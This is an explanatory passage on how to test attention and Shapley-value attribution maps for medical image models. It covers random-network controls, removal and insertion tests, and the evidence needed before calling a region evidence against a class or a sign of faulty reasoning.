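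Adebayo and colleagues proposed related checks for image explanations in 2018. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes, they randomised a model's weights or trained it on random labels to see whether its maps changed. Many maps stayed much the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists plain gradients and integrated gradients among the methods that passed and guided backpropagation among those that failed. It gives no result for KernelSHAP.

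A random network also produces attention weights and Shapley values. Its Shapley values can be correct, because even a random network responds to changes in its input, but the resulting pattern is not something the model has learned.

To use this control, researchers would calculate both maps for the trained network and for several random copies, using the same images, regions and replacements. They could then compare how often attended regions have negative contributions. Suppose 24 of 40 attended regions have negative contributions in the trained network, and positive and negative values are equally common in the random ones. If the regions are independent, chance would produce at least 24 negative values about 13% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of a learned pattern. Comparing signs and ranks is safer than comparing sizes, because random networks can have much smaller outputs.

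Randomising only part of a model can answer a narrower question. If a model has a separate attention branch, researchers could choose regions with a randomised copy of that branch and measure their contributions with the trained model. If these contributions were negative as often as those of regions chosen by the trained branch, the trained attention would not explain how often they are negative.

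*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such controls a low bar. Passing them shows that a pattern depends on training, but several explanations may still fit it. One reason is overdetermination, where several routes through the network are each enough to produce the output. Removing one route then changes little, even if the network was using it. The paper recommends more targeted interventions in such cases.

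### Which test to run next

The best next test depends on which of the four patterns a region shows:

| Pattern | What it supports | What it does not show | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended and positive | The region raises the score on average, relative to its replacement. | Which feature in the region matters, or whether it is medically relevant. | Insert the suspected feature elsewhere and see whether the score rises. |
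| Attended and near zero | The region has little average effect. | That the model ignores it, since other regions may contain the same evidence or its effects may cancel out. | Remove the region alone, then together with others. |
| Attended and negative | The region lowers the score on average, relative to its replacement. | That it lowers the score in the full image, or that the model treats it as evidence against the class. | Change the replacement, then remove the region alone and together with others. |
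| Unattended but influential | The score depends on the region or reacts to its replacement. | That the model has a hidden reason for its prediction, since the map may omit some layers or branches. | Change the replacement and repeat the test on a random network. |

Removal and insertion can give different results without either being wrong. If a scan contains two obvious tumours, removing one may hardly change the model's score, but inserting it into a healthy scan could raise the score sharply. An insertion test needs a control, such as an irrelevant object of the same size in the same place, because the model may react to the edit itself.

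### Three claims about a negative region

The weakest claim is that the region affects the output. To support it, researchers need to replace the region and show that the score changes more than when they replace similar control regions. The change should also be larger than the sampling error and appear with several realistic replacements, but the region does not need a high attention weight.

The claim that the model treats the region as evidence against a class needs further support. The region should lower the class's score relative to rival classes, and its effect should keep the same sign when different content replaces the region and when other regions are missing. Inserting the same feature into other images should usually lower the class's score too.

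A lower score can also result from disrupting the model. Mall and colleagues found a direction in their model's internal vectors for each of 41 medical findings. In cases without the finding, subtracting this direction always lowered the logit for the finding's name, but for 21 of the 41 findings, adding it did too. Some of these drops may therefore have come from disturbing the vectors rather than removing evidence for the finding.

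Even a feature that consistently lowers the score may be a suppressor variable, which corrects for noise elsewhere in the image. Inserting more of a suppressor would also lower the score, so this test cannot rule one out, and researchers need to check the labelled data too. If the feature is more common in images without the disease, the model may have learned it as evidence against the disease. If it is about equally common in images with and without the disease but makes predictions more accurate, it is more likely to be a correction.

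The strongest claim is that the model reasons wrongly. Neither kind of map can establish this alone, because it requires an independent standard for what should affect the prediction. Researchers need to identify the suspect feature, show that it has no legitimate connection with the outcome, and find the same effect in many cases. They should also test whether reducing the model's reliance on the feature makes predictions more accurate for new patients, especially those from hospitals where the feature is rarer or more common. A model can reach a correct prediction through faulty reasoning, and an unexpected region may be legitimately informative, such as bone that reveals a patient's age.
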